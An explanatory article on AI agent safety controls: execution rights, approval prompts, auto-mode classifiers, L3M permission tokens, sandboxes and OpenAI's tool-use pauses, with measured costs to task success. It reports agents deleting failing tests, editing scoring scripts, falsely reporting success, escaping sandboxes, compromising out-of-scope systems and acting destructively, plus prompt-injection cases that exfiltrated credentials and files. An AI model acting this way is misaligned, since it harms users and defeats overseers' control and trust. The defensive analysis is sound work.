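# Trade-offs between agent autonomy and safety: execution rights, checksummed templates and a protected control layer

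## Agents that act, and the three restrictions

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text, so it can't change anything on a computer by itself. Agents became useful, and risky, once builders connected these models to software that runs commands, edits files and reaches other machines. Some agents now rewrite parts of that software. To limit the damage, builders can withhold the right to run code, confine the agent to templates fixed in advance, or put the controlling program out of the agent's reach. Each restriction reduces what the agent can do or learn, and the size of that loss has to be measured.

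An agent might maintain a software repository, which stores a project's code and every past change to it. The agent updates the project's dependencies, which are libraries that other people write and keep changing. It also repairs code that the updates break, runs the project's tests, and writes small tools for recurring chores. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributed nearly half of the agent actions it sampled to software engineering. However, it counted individual actions, which favours work with many small steps.

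### The loop

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe the agent's cycle as plan, act, observe, repeat. What matters for safety is which piece of software does which part. The software around the model is the harness, and one pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the task, its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the history so far.
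2. The model produces text, which may include a tool call: the name of a tool and the inputs for it, such as a test command to run.
3. The harness checks the call against its rules and either executes it or refuses.
4. The harness adds the result, or the refusal, to the history and calls the model again.
5. The loop ends when the model answers without a tool call, or when it hits a limit on turns or spending.

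In Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks for a fix to some failing tests, a task the repository agent could also be given. The model first requests a test run, and three tests fail. On the second turn, it requests the code file and the test file. On the third, it requests an edit and another test run. All three tests pass, and the model finishes with a one-line report. A cap of two turns would have stopped the agent before the edit.

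The model only proposes actions, and the harness executes them. A builder can therefore block an action between steps 2 and 3. Anthropic notes that when the harness refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A different approach can get around the refusal if another permitted command has the same effect as the blocked one.

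### Model, harness, control layer, sandbox

Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, define the harness as the software layer between the model and its environment. This excludes the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and the thing the agent works on, here the repository. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, adds that a harness must contain at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions.

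An experiment in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) illustrates why. In one arm, the agent received a rules file that forbade it to finish with an empty or untested change, but nothing in the code enforced the rule. On 20 bug-fixing tasks from a project the rule-writing system had not seen, the number of runs that ended with such a change rose from three (15%) to six (30%). These numbers are far too small to show that written rules make matters worse, but they do show that this rule did not prevent such endings. In another arm, which also included several other changes, the harness itself blocked these endings, and they fell to zero.

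The control layer is the part of the harness that sets permissions, budgets, logs and grading. Much of a harness lies outside this layer. For instance, changing the code that shortens long test outputs gives the agent no new authority. *HERA* (2026), a system that optimizes harnesses automatically, makes roughly the same division. Its optimizer may revise prompts, memory management and the harness's own tools, but not the scoring rules, the execution budgets or the tools that act on the environment. Shah and Kathrotia generalize this idea into a rule that the editable harness must never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. Whether the rule holds in practice depends on where the control layer is located.

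A sandbox is a confined place to run code, with limited access to files, network and other programs. Gertler and colleagues give a good reason to treat sandboxes and permissions separately: each can fail while the other works. The repository agent could delete the project's test folder without leaving its sandbox, which is a permission failure. If a process escapes the sandbox, no approval rule can contain it.

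The agent's helper tools are harder to classify. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the infrastructure that builders supply from the code that agents create and run for themselves, such as tests, temporary tools and reusable skills. But a helper script that begins as ordinary output becomes part of the harness once the harness lists it among the available tools, and the agent has then changed itself.

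### Three freedoms that "autonomy" runs together

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It distinguishes this from agency, the capacity to act, which depends partly on the available tools. An agent that runs all day unattended but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include an agent's freedom to generate its own goals and means. For the restrictions discussed here, it helps to split autonomy into acting without approval, choosing one's own methods, and changing oneself.

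Acting without approval means the repository agent can install a new library version without anyone confirming the step. Users grant this freedom more readily as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its coding agent, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. So users can still supervise an agent without approving each step, at least when someone is watching.

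An agent's freedom to choose its own methods is separate from its ability to work unattended. An agent may run all night with only five fixed commands, or it may write any command it likes but wait for a person to approve each one. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) sorts physics agents along roughly this dimension, from free-form systems that write their own code for each analysis to systems that can only call a library of functions that physicists have already validated.

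Self-modification means that an agent makes a lasting change to its own prompts, tools, memory or code. *Self-Harness* (2026) studied whether a fixed model could improve the harness that governs it, and kept only the edits that passed a regression test. The worry is that such changes add up. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that first edits a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally disables the approval step for that tool. Even if no single edit looks like a loss of control, together they weaken the checks on the agent and widen its authority.

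### Learning and openness

Learning here means improvement from experience, whether within one task or carried over to later ones. The repository agent could learn through five channels:

- Results of running code. A failed test shows what a library update broke. Fu and colleagues treat compilers, type checkers and tests as sensors whose readings guide the next attempt. The information vanishes at the end of the task unless something stores it.
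- Stored memory. The agent might note that a certain library renames its functions at every major release. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) lists five systems that let an agent write lasting notes of this kind, and none of them requires a measured check that a note does no damage before keeping it.
- New tools, such as a script that lists every place where the project calls a given library.
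- Edits to the harness. Shah and Kathrotia kept the model frozen and edited only the code around it, one module at a time. On 40 held-out bug-fixing tasks, the agent went from solving 2 to solving 16.
- Changed model weights. This usually happens at the company that trains the model, not in the course of repository work. It also disturbs the other channels, since a retrained model fails in new ways and older harness checks may no longer fit.

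Openness is the range of tasks and methods available to an agent beyond those its designers listed. It is separate from learning. An agent with five fixed commands remains entirely closed even if it gets better at choosing among them. An agent that can choose its commands freely is open, whether or not it has any memory of earlier work.

Some steps in a job need more openness than others. Menzo and colleagues recommend free-form work while a method is still evolving, and a fixed, validated operation once it has settled. By that standard, a fixed command clearly suits running the repository's test suite, but not repairing code after an unfamiliar library change, because nobody can write down the repair in advance. A restriction that doesn't hinder testing may therefore make the repair impossible.

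### Where the harm comes from

Some harm comes from simple error. Reid and colleagues mention that agents fabricate answers, lose track of the task over long contexts, and misstate their confidence. Macedo dwells on a failure that matters a great deal for unattended work, in which the agent hits an obstacle and falsely reports success. A maintainer who reads "all tests pass" may then release a broken version.

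Outsiders can also cause harm. The repository agent reads release notes, bug reports and library code that strangers wrote, and the model receives all of it in the same stream of text as its genuine instructions. Gertler and colleagues describe a reported vulnerability in a connection between Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the database service Supabase. The agent treated text from ordinary users like its real commands, so a stranger could trigger database operations that only the agent had permission to perform. Stored memory makes this worse, because an instruction planted in the agent's notes can resurface in later tasks.

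The third source of harm is selection by a score that can rise without the work improving, which requires neither a mistake nor an attacker. Builders use scores to select agents, and agents use them to select their own changes. If the repository agent's score is the share of tests that pass, deleting a failing test raises it. In a review of other groups' audits, Shah and Kathrotia report cases of agents looking up the human fix in a project's history, weakening test assertions, and editing scoring scripts they could access. Automated self-improvement amplifies these shortcuts because it keeps whichever version scores highest and cannot detect how that version got its score.

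Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the permissions its current task needs, which limits the damage it can do if something goes wrong. For agents that edit their own harness, Shah and Kathrotia add that a modified version must never give itself more access to files, the network or other programs than its parent had.

### The restrictions, applied to the repository agent

One restriction withholds execution. The agent may write a repair or a helper script, but the harness will not run the tests, the script or anything else for it.

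With fixed templates, the agent may act only through prompts, plans and commands that a human approved in advance, such as an update command with blanks for the library and the version. The harness rejects any template whose checksum (a short value computed from the file's bytes) differs from the approved one.

With a protected control layer, the agent may run code and rewrite its own tools and prompts, but it cannot alter the program that sets its permissions and budgets, keeps its logs and grades its work.

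As an intermediate option, builders can also let the agent change itself if the change first passes an acceptance test that the agent does not control. They can combine all of these measures, and the drawbacks don't necessarily add up. For example, an agent that can't run anything has little use for a helper tool, so also forbidding it to write one takes little more away from it.

### Measuring the trade

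Let W be the share of permitted tasks an agent completes and U the average number of unauthorized effects it causes per run, each measured with and without the restriction. The restriction reduces W by W(without) − W(with) and U by U(without) − U(with). Neither measure means much alone, because an agent that does nothing causes no unauthorized effects but also completes no tasks.

The model must stay the same in both conditions, because the harness alone can change results substantially. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile-software tasks in which one model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The sixfold ratio is shaky, because it compares one task with six and the test did not equalize computing effort. Still, anyone who changed the model and the restriction together, or several parts of the harness at once, could not tell which change had made the difference.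 Menzo and colleagues ask for model, harness and tools to remain separable for this reason.

Safety results are at least as sensitive to the set-up. During internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls and compromised some of the company's own research infrastructure and third-party systems. OpenAI then built a new evaluation and, according to Gertler and colleagues, reported that the measured tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems can fall more than 100-fold under its production harness and system prompt, compared with its research set-up. This result is preliminary, comes from the developer and concerns a single evaluation, and it does not separate the effect of the harness from that of the prompt. Judging any restriction requires measuring both U and W in the same runs, but this evaluation covers only U and the mobile-software test covers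 only W.

It also needs a fixed definition of "unauthorized". An effect is unauthorized if it falls outside the agent's grant, the set of permissions given to it by a human or a parent agent. If the repository agent deletes a failing test, the deletion is unauthorized only if the agent's permission to edit code excluded tests. Someone therefore has to write down the grant before the first run.

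## Withholding the right to execute

One entry in that grant, the execution right, determines whether code or commands the agent writes may run. It is separate from the permission to write them.

Builders rarely give or refuse this right outright. They decide which programs may run, who has to agree first, and what a running program can reach. Five settings are common:

| Setting | What happens to a command the agent wants to run | Who enforces the limit | Harm that remains |
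|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | The agent writes it down, and a person may run it by hand | The harness, which has no tool for running anything | A person or another program runs something harmful |
| Approval of each action | The harness shows it to a person and waits | The harness holds the call, and the person judges it | The person approves without reading |
| Fixed list of tools | The harness runs it only if it is a call to a listed tool | The harness | A listed tool does damage with bad inputs, or several harmless tools do damage together |
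| Sandbox without network | It runs at once in a confined space | The operating system or a virtual machine | The agent ruins files inside the sandbox, or its output does harm later |
| Unrestricted execution | It runs at once with the user's own access | Nobody, beyond the limits on the user's account | Anything the user could do |

The order is only approximate. A fixed list of tools that includes one for deleting customer records is more dangerous than free use of an empty sandbox. Products also combine settings. Claude Code, for example, can run commands freely inside a sandbox and ask a person about anything outside it.

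### When other people and programs run the text

An agent that can only make proposals can still cause harm, because people and programs act on the text it writes. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a harness from Amazon that ties every permission to something the software can check. But they list the model's prose, and whatever a person pastes from it, as a channel that none of their permissions cover.

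People run text that others send them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a security exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The employee launched Claude Code with the prompt, which contained routine setup steps along with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. In 25 repeats, the agent sent the credentials 24 times. The researcher didn't need the right to execute anything on the employee's machine, and an agent that could only write emails could have sent the same message.

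Some programs execute text without anyone deciding that they should. Claude Code used to read a project's settings file at start-up, before asking the user whether to trust the folder. The file could define a hook, a command that runs automatically at a set moment, so opening a stranger's repository could run the stranger's command. Anthropic fixed this by reading the settings only after the user agrees. Many software projects run code automatically by design, using a server that runs their tests whenever a change arrives. If the repository agent adds a test file, the server can run the agent's code even though the agent's own harness ran nothing. Eisenach and colleagues point out that compiling can also execute code, since build recipes and compiler plugins run code during the build.

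After the exercise, Anthropic staff shared the working prompt in their internal chat, and someone then noticed that some of the company's agents also read that chat.

Withholding execution helps only to the extent that every person or system that might run the output checks it first. For software builds, Eisenach and colleagues suggest using two agents. The builder may write and compile the code but not run the finished program, and the runner may run the program but not change it. The build itself still needs a sandbox, and an instruction planted in the builder's input can still produce a malicious program, but nobody runs that program without a separate hand-off.

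### What approval of each action catches

When a person must approve each command, the protection depends on how carefully that person reads it. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Claude Code started out asking before it changed files or ran commands, except for a few harmless ones such as printing a file. The company found that constant clicking led to approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

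Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97%. These rates don't prove inattention, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The gap may reflect inattention to individual requests, but a plan also contains more to disagree with than a request to list a folder.

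Better evidence comes from a controlled study that Anthropic commissioned. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and none of their own work was at stake. Developers on their own projects may well do better, but their refusal rate would have to be nearly four times as high to stop half of such commands.

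Many users also switch the checks off. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that always allows certain shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, and such a program can do nearly everything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission prompts bypassed. So a product designed to require approval for each action often runs with unrestricted execution in practice.

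### Letting software do the approving

Anthropic's response, auto mode, hands most approvals to a classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs. File reads and searches skip this check, as do edits inside the project, because the user can review those edits later in the version history. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval.

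The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands in the tester study, or 89%. It did slightly worse on Anthropic's earlier set of 52 real actions in which agents had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17% (the 95% interval is wide, about 9% to 30%, because the set is small). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

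Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so if they preferred manual approval for riskier work, that would explain some of the gap. Anthropic recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

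Fixed rules are an alternative to a classifier. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For instance, before a money transfer, if the recipient isn't a family member, the harness asks the user to confirm. The harness can also stop the agent, substitute another action, or make the model re-examine its plan. In tests on code-writing agents, the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions and added only milliseconds. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they identified about 87% of the risky code.

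Rules are easier to inspect than a model's judgement, but they match only the actions they describe. A rule that looks for the shell's delete command will miss a Python script that deletes the same files. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge what an action would do and to consider the contents of any script the agent wrote earlier. This catches more disguised actions, but nobody can fully predict the classifier's decisions.

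### From a grant to a list of tools

With a fixed list of tools, the builder decides beforehand what the agent can call, so nobody has to judge each command. Xu (2025), in *Every Software as an Agent*, compares agents that call functions defined by an application's developers with agents that write new code and run it inside the application. Based on judgement rather than measurement, Xu rates the predefined functions as safe but narrow, and the free code as the broadest and least safe option. Predefined functions are safer because an agent limited to them can't put the application into a state that none of them produce. This protection disappears if one item on the list is too general, such as a Python interpreter, because the list then hardly restricts what the agent can do.

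In L3M, the list of tools follows from the agent's permissions. The system is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. An agent gets its tools in the following way:

1. A human writes a root grant, which records whether the agent may, say, use the network, run shell commands or create other agents.
2. When the agent starts, the harness creates a token for each permission in the grant. A token carries its own limits. The network token names the hosts the agent may contact, and the file token names the folders it may write to.
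3. The harness offers the model only those tools whose tokens exist. A forbidden tool is absent, so there is no call for the harness to refuse.
4. When the model calls a tool, the code that performs the operation checks the token's limits again. At this point it also catches tricks such as a link inside a permitted folder that points outside it.

An agent can pass permissions on to agents it creates, but it can't give them more than it holds, and it can't grant permissions to itself. Eisenach and colleagues assume that an attacker may take over the model completely through something the model reads. The attacker can then make the model request anything, but a request succeeds only if the agent's existing permissions allow it.

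Tokens determine what an agent can do, but L3M needs a separate rule for which permitted actions someone should review first. It sorts tools into four tiers by how far the harness can undo their effects: "jail" for reading only, "tame" for changes the harness can reverse, "feral" for changes it can reverse only in the agent's own records, and "wild" for the rest. A tool also counts as tame if tokens limit the reach of all its effects, even if nobody can undo them. By default, therefore, an action goes unreviewed if the harness can undo it or a token limited its reach in advance.

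The repository agent's work includes examples of each case:

- Editing a file is tame because the harness can undo it. Before the edit, the harness saves the old contents in Git, the version-control system, and it can restore them exactly as long as Git still holds the saved copy.
- Pushing changes to a named remote (a copy of the repository on another machine) is tame for a different reason. Other people may download the changes within seconds, so the harness can't take them back. But the human approved that destination when setting the token's limits.
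- A shell command is wild. It runs in a sandbox with no network, but the harness has no way to reverse a command that has already run, and no token limits its reach. The harness sends every such command to review.

The push is a weak point in this rule because the push token limits where the data goes but not what the data contains. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to read a secret key can copy it into a file and push the file, and that L3M can do nothing about it afterwards.

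Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which it needed to function. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic now treats approval of an address as approval of every function available there, and its filter rejects requests that carry any key other than the one issued to that session.

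### Review in L3M, and what the proofs cover

In L3M, a second model reviews a wild action before it can go to a person. This reviewer reads the proposed call and the agent's stated reason, then rates the call safe or wild. The agent may then keep the call, withdraw it, or switch to a tame tool that does the same job. If the agent keeps a call rated wild, it has to defend the call, by default for one more round. A person decides only if the agent and the reviewer still disagree. When nobody is present, the harness rejects the call unless the user has set it to approve.

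Eisenach and colleagues tested this on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of jobs that an agent carries out through a command line. Shell commands made up about a quarter of all tool calls, and about 90% of them ended with a safe verdict. In 6% of reviewed calls, the agent switched to a tame tool, and in another 2% it withdrew the call. The remaining 2.4% ended in a disagreement for a person to settle. This is roughly one question per 165 tool calls, few enough that a person might read each one.

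The review added about 2.6 model calls and a median of 8.6 seconds to each shell command, and raised the total number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by about 50%. It made no measurable difference to how many tasks the agent completed, whereas taking the shell away did. The experiment used ordinary tasks, not attacks, so it can't show whether review prevents harm (in the terms introduced earlier, it measured W but not U).

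Each theorem that Eisenach and colleagues prove covers a single check in the code. One shows that a file tool can't name a path that climbs out of the agent's folders, and another that a tool whose effects are neither reversible nor bounded always goes to review under the default setting. The claim that the checks work together across a whole session rests on argument and tests. An agent that reads a key, writes it to a file and pushes the file can pass every check. The theorems also don't address whether an action was sensible. An agent that makes a reversible edit for a bad reason gets no review, and the checks don't distinguish a faulty repair from a good one.

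The human can also remove the protection. L3M lets them combine private source code with access to any website in a single grant, or turn review off entirely. A grant can even include a shell with no sandbox. Review is the only safeguard for that shell, and Eisenach and colleagues don't count review as a security boundary.

### Free execution behind a boundary

Claude Code's sandbox instead lets the agent run shell commands without asking, but those commands can write only to the working folder and connect only to approved servers. The operating system applies the same limits to any program that a command starts. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. That figure doesn't measure accidents, but people are more likely to read a prompt when they see one where they used to see six.

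The sandbox has to restrict both file access and network access. An agent that follows a planted instruction could send the user's login keys to an attacker if the network were open. If only the network were restricted, the agent could tamper with the system outside the working folder, escape the sandbox and then gain network access.

Whether commands inside such a boundary need further review, as they get in L3M, depends mostly on what the boundary encloses. A repository agent working on a disposable copy can at worst destroy that copy, but a mistaken deletion is permanent if the folder holds the only copy of a developer's uncommitted changes. Anthropic has addressed part of this problem by giving its auto mode classifier the state of the repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work.

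Cutting off the network also interferes with the repository agent's main job, since new library versions come from other machines. L3M handles this by splitting the job into stages. The fetching stage has network access but can read only the public list of library versions, and it downloads the versions listed. The build stage can read the private source code but has no network access. If a library is missing, the build fails, and the harness does not reconnect to look for it. A malicious library can still arrive through the fetching stage, run during the build and read the source code, but it has no connection through which to send the code out.

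Sandboxes can also fail from the inside. Anthropic says that its models have sometimes escaped one to complete a task. Claude Code also allows commands to run without the sandbox's restrictions. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to restrict each command, and a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can get it to run one unrestricted. Nor does a sandbox protect against flaws in the agent's finished work. A bad repair can pass its tests offline and cause trouble only after a maintainer releases it.

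Without a sandbox, an agent's mistakes directly affect real systems. Anthropic's internal log includes one agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, another that uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster, and a third that tried to change the structure of a live database. No attacker was involved in these cases, which Anthropic attributes to overeagerness, where an agent trying to help goes further than the user intended.

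### OpenAI withdraws tool use

A company can also withdraw the right to execute after granting it. OpenAI did so twice in 2026, both times after its agents had gone beyond their instructions on other organizations' systems. After the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused all runs in its research clusters in which its frontier models could execute code. It later wrote that securing these environments had brought its research great cost and delays.

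OpenAI then tried to make tool use safe enough to continue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a monitoring system for training and evaluations in which the more capable models use tools. In August, OpenAI extended the system to all tool use by Astra, its newest model. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and must pause the run if they can't, as Forlini (2026) also reports. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

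The monitoring did not prevent a second withdrawal. In late September, OpenAI said it would pause "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a finished model. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) describes the decision only as a pause in training. The two accounts probably overlap, because much of today's training has models act through tools and rewards them for good results. Read literally, the pause still allows the models to produce text without tools.

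A pause like this is useful in an emergency because it works before anyone knows which permission failed. But it stops harmless runs as well as dangerous ones. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to need further pauses as AI develops. As of early October 2026, it was unclear whether the pause had ended.

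## What an agent loses when it cannot run its own work

An agent that can't run code can still read it and reason about what it will do, which is enough for many repairs. But reading alone is a poor way to learn which error a program will produce, how long it will take to run, or how someone else's library behaves in cases its documentation doesn't cover.

Agents that can run code do so largely to look such things up. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined the test files that agents write while fixing bugs. For all five models they compared, statements that print a value outnumbered statements that check one. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 prints and 5 checks per task, counting only solved tasks where it wrote tests.

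Timing is especially hard to predict from code alone, because it also depends on the hardware. *Less is more* (2026) varied only the performance measurements that an agent received while it sped up 48 GPU kernels (small programs for graphics processors). Measurements consistently helped, and choosing them separately for each kernel helped further.

### One repair, with and without test runs

Suppose the repository agent updates a date library. The release notes list a function's new name but omit that it now returns universal time instead of local time.

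Without the execution right, the agent reads the notes and renames every call to the old function. It rereads its edits, sees nothing wrong and submits the repair. The program starts normally, but every appointment in it is an hour off.

With the execution right, the repair might go like this:

1. The agent installs the new version and runs the tests. Forty fail, all because the old function name no longer exists.
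2. It changes the name everywhere and runs the tests again. Two still fail, because they expect 09:00 and get 08:00.
3. It prints the returned value, sees the time zone attached to it, and adds a conversion. All the tests pass.
4. The test run now takes six minutes instead of two. The agent times the function, finds that it reloads a file on every call, and changes the code to load the file once.

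The agent without execution could have found the time change in the library's source code, but it had no reason to look there because it couldn't see the tests fail. If nobody had written a test that checks a time of day, the second agent would have submitted the same faulty repair as the first.

### What repeated attempts are worth

Running the tests lets an agent detect a failed repair and try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.4 and the tests reliably expose failure, an agent allowed three attempts produces a correct repair with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784. Under the same assumptions, an agent that can't run anything has to submit its first attempt and succeeds with probability 0.4, about half as often.

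Both assumptions are optimistic. Attempts on the same task aren't independent if some tasks are harder than others, because a failure suggests the task is hard. Tests also miss some wrong repairs. Suppose they catch a wrong repair with probability c and never reject a correct one, and the agent submits the first attempt that passes, or the third if none does. Its chance of success is 0.4 × (1 + 0.6c + (0.6c)²), which is 0.784 when c is 1 and falls quickly as c shrinks.

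| Assumptions | Chance of a correct repair |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.40 |
| Three independent attempts, tests expose every failure | 0.78 |
| Three independent attempts, tests expose half of failures | 0.56 |
| Three independent attempts, tests expose a fifth of failures | 0.45 |
| Half the tasks easy (0.7 per attempt) and half hard (0.1), tests expose every failure | 0.62 |
| The same mix of tasks, tests expose a fifth of failures | 0.43 |

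The formula also leaves out tests that reject a correct repair, which are common when a model writes the tests. *REAgent* (2026) counted a generated test as correct if it behaved as it should with the human fix in place. Tests meant to reproduce the bug also had to fail without that fix. Between 23% and 46% of its tests were correct, compared with 13% for a simpler method. It still found that imperfect tests improved the repairs overall.

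In measurements, second attempts succeed much less often than they would if they were independent of the first. In *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding model that solved 45.2% of 26 C++ tasks at first and 61.5% after one round of test results. Two independent attempts, each with a 45.2% success rate, would have solved 70%. In *ExecCritic* (2026), where a separately trained model writes the tests, feedback raised one repair model's success rate on a standard set of software bugs from 67.6% to 70.9% and another's from 68.3% to 72.6%, so it fixed only 10% to 14% of the initial failures.

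An error message seems to make the next attempt better than a fresh one, but the gain is uneven. *VisualCoding* (2026) had a model search for programs to solve two sets of visual problems. Searching with the results of earlier candidates, rather than without them, raised accuracy from 73.5% to 75.9% on one set and from 46.0% to 46.6% on the other. *LLM4LLM* (2026) found that ten rounds of feedback produced correct code for all 100 of its GPU tasks with each of three models. However, independent sampling often found faster code, because the feedback loop used many of its turns to repair a single early design.

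*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in numerical search problems, where models kept proposing points close to their best result so far. In its programming experiments, repeated feedback generally raised the share of correct programs in CUDA, a common language for graphics processors, and lowered it in a much rarer language. *KernelBench* (2025) had already noted that more attempts help little when each has a tiny chance of success.

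Feedback helps most when the message points to the fault. *PROBE* (2026) found that feedback mainly removed compilation errors, while crashes, timeouts and wrong answers changed much less. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) found the same pattern in models with one to three billion parameters. The models fixed misspelled names and syntax errors at high rates, but a message such as "expected 5, got 3" gave them only a symptom. In the date-library repair, the message at step 1 points to the fault, while the message at step 2 gives only a symptom.

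### Bug repair without execution

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. They gave each task to the same agent and model with and without execution. In the restricted runs, they told the agent not to run tests or project scripts and left the project's dependencies uninstalled.

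Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 127 tasks without execution and 131 with it. With GPT-5.2, OpenAI's coding agent Codex solved 147 without execution and 148 with it. The average difference of 1.25 percentage points isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't prove execution is worthless. Treating the 400 pairs of runs as independent gives a rough 95% interval from 1.7 points worse with execution to 4.2 points better.

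Claude Code tried to run tests on 34 of the 200 tasks despite the restriction, so Lin and colleagues repeated half of its runs with the execution commands blocked in the harness. Claude Code then solved 63 of 100 tasks, compared with 67 when it could execute freely. Without execution, it also used 56–62% fewer tokens and about half the time, while Codex saved much less.

Several findings help explain why the loss is so small. On the tasks they solved, both agents edited the right file at least 95% of the time, with or without execution, and 54–66% of all their repairs took a single edit. The agents' own tests were also weak. Among the tasks that an agent failed both with and without execution, and on which it tested its repair, the tests had passed at least once in 81% of Claude Code's tasks and in all of Codex's. These results resemble the rows of the table in which tests expose few failures,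 although the 81% and 100% are shares of whole tasks, not of individual wrong attempts.

A restricted agent can also benefit from reading tests that it may not run. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) points out that visible tests protect existing behaviour and also reveal the names and conventions that later work has to follow.

Training may explain more of the result, because the models could have seen the published fixes. Lin and colleagues tried to rule this out with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model whose training data ended before the release of SWE-bench Verified, the source of half the tasks. It solved 20 of 200 tasks under either condition. This check is weak because SWE-bench Verified draws on an older benchmark of bugs that developers had already fixed in public, so the model could still have seen the fixes. An agent that solves one task in ten also leaves little room for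 a difference to appear.

Chen and colleagues tried a milder restriction. They left execution available but told two models that usually write many tests to stop creating test files. Out of 500 tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer. Neither change is statistically significant, but the confidence intervals include losses of up to about six percentage points.

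The form of execution seems to matter less. CodeAct (2024) argued early on for letting agents act by writing Python, which allows them to combine tools and revise their code after seeing the result. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compared a full set of coding tools, a command shell with read-only file tools, and a single tool that runs code. Success rates were within three points of each other, and the main difference was cost.

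### Terminal work without a shell

The loss looks larger in the Amazon evaluation of L3M. Eisenach and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 three times on each of the 37 Terminal-Bench tasks mentioned earlier, with a limit of 75 minutes per attempt. They left out tasks on which a public Claude Code run had taken a median of more than an hour. One version of L3M offered only tame tools, which need no review.

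| Configuration | Tasks solved at least once in three attempts | Model calls | Tokens (millions) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, permission checks off | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 | 24.6 |
| L3M with shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 | 25.4 |
| L3M with shell and review, two settings | 40.5% and 43.2% | 100.9 and 107.3 | 12.10 and 12.81 | 30.4 and 28.1 |
| L3M, tame tools only | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 | 21.6 |
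| L3M, tame tools, no agent-written programs | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 | 24.5 |

The last three columns are averages over successful attempts.

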